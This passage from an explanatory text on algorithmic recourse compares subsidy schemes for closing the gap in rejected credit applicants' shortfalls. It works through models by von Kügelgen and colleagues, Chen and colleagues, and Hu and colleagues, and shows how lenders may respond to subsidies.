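| 3 | 3.00 | 3.28 | 0.27 | 0.1% | 6.7% |

The second group has a longer lower tail, so its rejected members fall farther short on average at every cut-off. The gap narrows at a cut-off of 3 only because the lender rejects almost everyone. Each group's average shortfall is then close to the distance between the cut-off and the average income, which is the same for both groups.

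Separate cut-offs could close the gap, but one of them would have to move a long way. If the lender kept the first group's cut-off at zero, it would have to lower the second group's to about −3.6 and accept 96% of that group, although only half of its members deserve the card. If it kept the second group's at zero, it would have to raise the first group's to about 1.4 and accept only 7% of that group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that changing the classifier does not address the cause, which is the difference between the two populations.

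### The subsidy model

They propose changing incomes instead. In their model, some members of the second group ($A=0$) receive a payment:

$$T := (1-A)\,\mathbb{I}\{U_T < p\}, \qquad X := (2-A)\,U_X + s\,T\,\mathbb{I}\{U_X < t\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $U_T$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subsidy programme has three settings: the proportion $p$ of the group that a lottery selects, the eligibility threshold $t$, and the size $s$ of the payment. The programme uses a lottery because a fixed budget may not cover the minimum useful payment for everyone.

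Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow only thresholds of zero or below and payments of at most $-2t$. Someone exactly at the threshold has an income of $2t$, so the largest payment would bring them up to the cut-off and leave everyone poorer below it. The subsidy therefore changes no decisions and only brings rejected people closer to the cut-off.

With $p=1$, a threshold of −0.75 and a payment of 1.5, the programme pays about 45% of the second group's rejected members. This threshold reduces the gap more than any other, and it costs the most. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that the intervention makes the effort the same for rejected people in both groups, but their equations imply that it only shrinks the gap from 0.80 to 0.12. The second group's average shortfall falls by 1.5 × 0.453 = 0.68, from 1.60 to 0.92, while the first group's is 0.80.

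They propose comparing programmes by their cost, the total paid out, and their benefit, the reduction in the gap. In this model the two are equal, because each dollar reduces one rejected person's shortfall by a dollar. Spending 0.40 per rejected member of the second group therefore narrows the gap by 0.40, wherever the threshold is set. A government could do this by paying 0.5 to everyone below a threshold of −0.25, which covers about 80% of the rejected members, or by paying 3.0 to everyone below −1.5, which covers about 13%. Both options have the same cost and benefit in this model, so the choice depends on whether small payments to many people matter more than large payments to the poorest. If the lottery selects only half the group, both the spending and the reduction in the gap halve.

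A fixed payment also treats people just either side of the eligibility threshold very differently. Under the first programme, someone with an income of −1.52 receives 1.5 and ends up at −0.02, almost at the cut-off, while someone with an income of −1.48 receives nothing. Paying every rejected member of the second group half of their own shortfall would avoid this. It would cost 0.80 per rejected member and close the gap completely, because the rejected members of both groups would then have the same distribution of incomes.

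For real populations, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest directing subsidies to people whose cost of recourse differs most from their twin's. Identifying these people requires a causal model, which developers rarely have. Anyone who subsidises only one protected group must also justify that choice to people in the other group with the same income.

### Who pays for subsidies

A constraint like the 2019 one puts the burden on the lender, which has to issue cards to people it would otherwise reject. Equalised advice puts it on rejected applicants, who get recommendations that are harder to follow. A subsidy shifts it to whoever funds the subsidy, and who benefits depends on how the lender responds.

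*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) studies subsidies in which a third party, such as a government, pays a fixed share of everyone's recourse costs. In the model, rejected applicants can improve their features or lie by copying a profile they know the lender has accepted. Advice reveals such profiles, so a lender that maximises its own returns often withholds it. Subsidies make honest improvement more attractive than copying, and they also benefit the lender.

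They simulated this on law school, income and credit data. Large subsidies shrank the differences between groups in both recourse rates and costs, but small subsidies could widen the difference in the share of people who take up recourse. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, and recourse costs 1.2 in one group and 3 in the other, so nobody acts. A 25% subsidy lowers the costs to 0.9 and 2.25, and only the first group acts. A 70% subsidy lowers them to 0.36 and 0.9, and both groups act.

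Subsidising everyone is also an expensive way to close a gap. In the credit-card example, paying half of every shortfall in both groups would reduce the gap by 0.40. If the groups are equally large, this would cost three times as much as achieving the same reduction by paying only the second group. Chen and colleagues leave open how to weigh the expense against the benefits.

Applicants can end up worse off if the lender pays part of their costs. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) models a lender that subsidises the disadvantaged group's attempts to raise their scores. These attempts don't make anyone more creditworthy, but qualified people need them to keep up with rivals who do the same. In one example, the lender's best plan is to pay 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raise the cut-off from 0.398 to 0.546. Even with the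 subsidy, a member of that group with a true score of 0.35 then pays 0.99 to reach the cut-off, up from 0.47. Some qualified members no longer get a loan. The advantaged group also loses, because it faces the higher cut-off without a subsidy, and only the lender gains.

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) examines investments that improve people's qualifications. Subsidising the disadvantaged group leads its members to invest more, but in some of the resulting equilibria the advantaged group invests less than before.

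Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid these reactions by holding the classifier fixed. Hu and colleagues advise lenders to do the same, because a subsidy can't backfire in this way if the lender keeps judging applicants as before. A government that funds subsidies would therefore need a way to stop lenders from raising their cut-offs in response.
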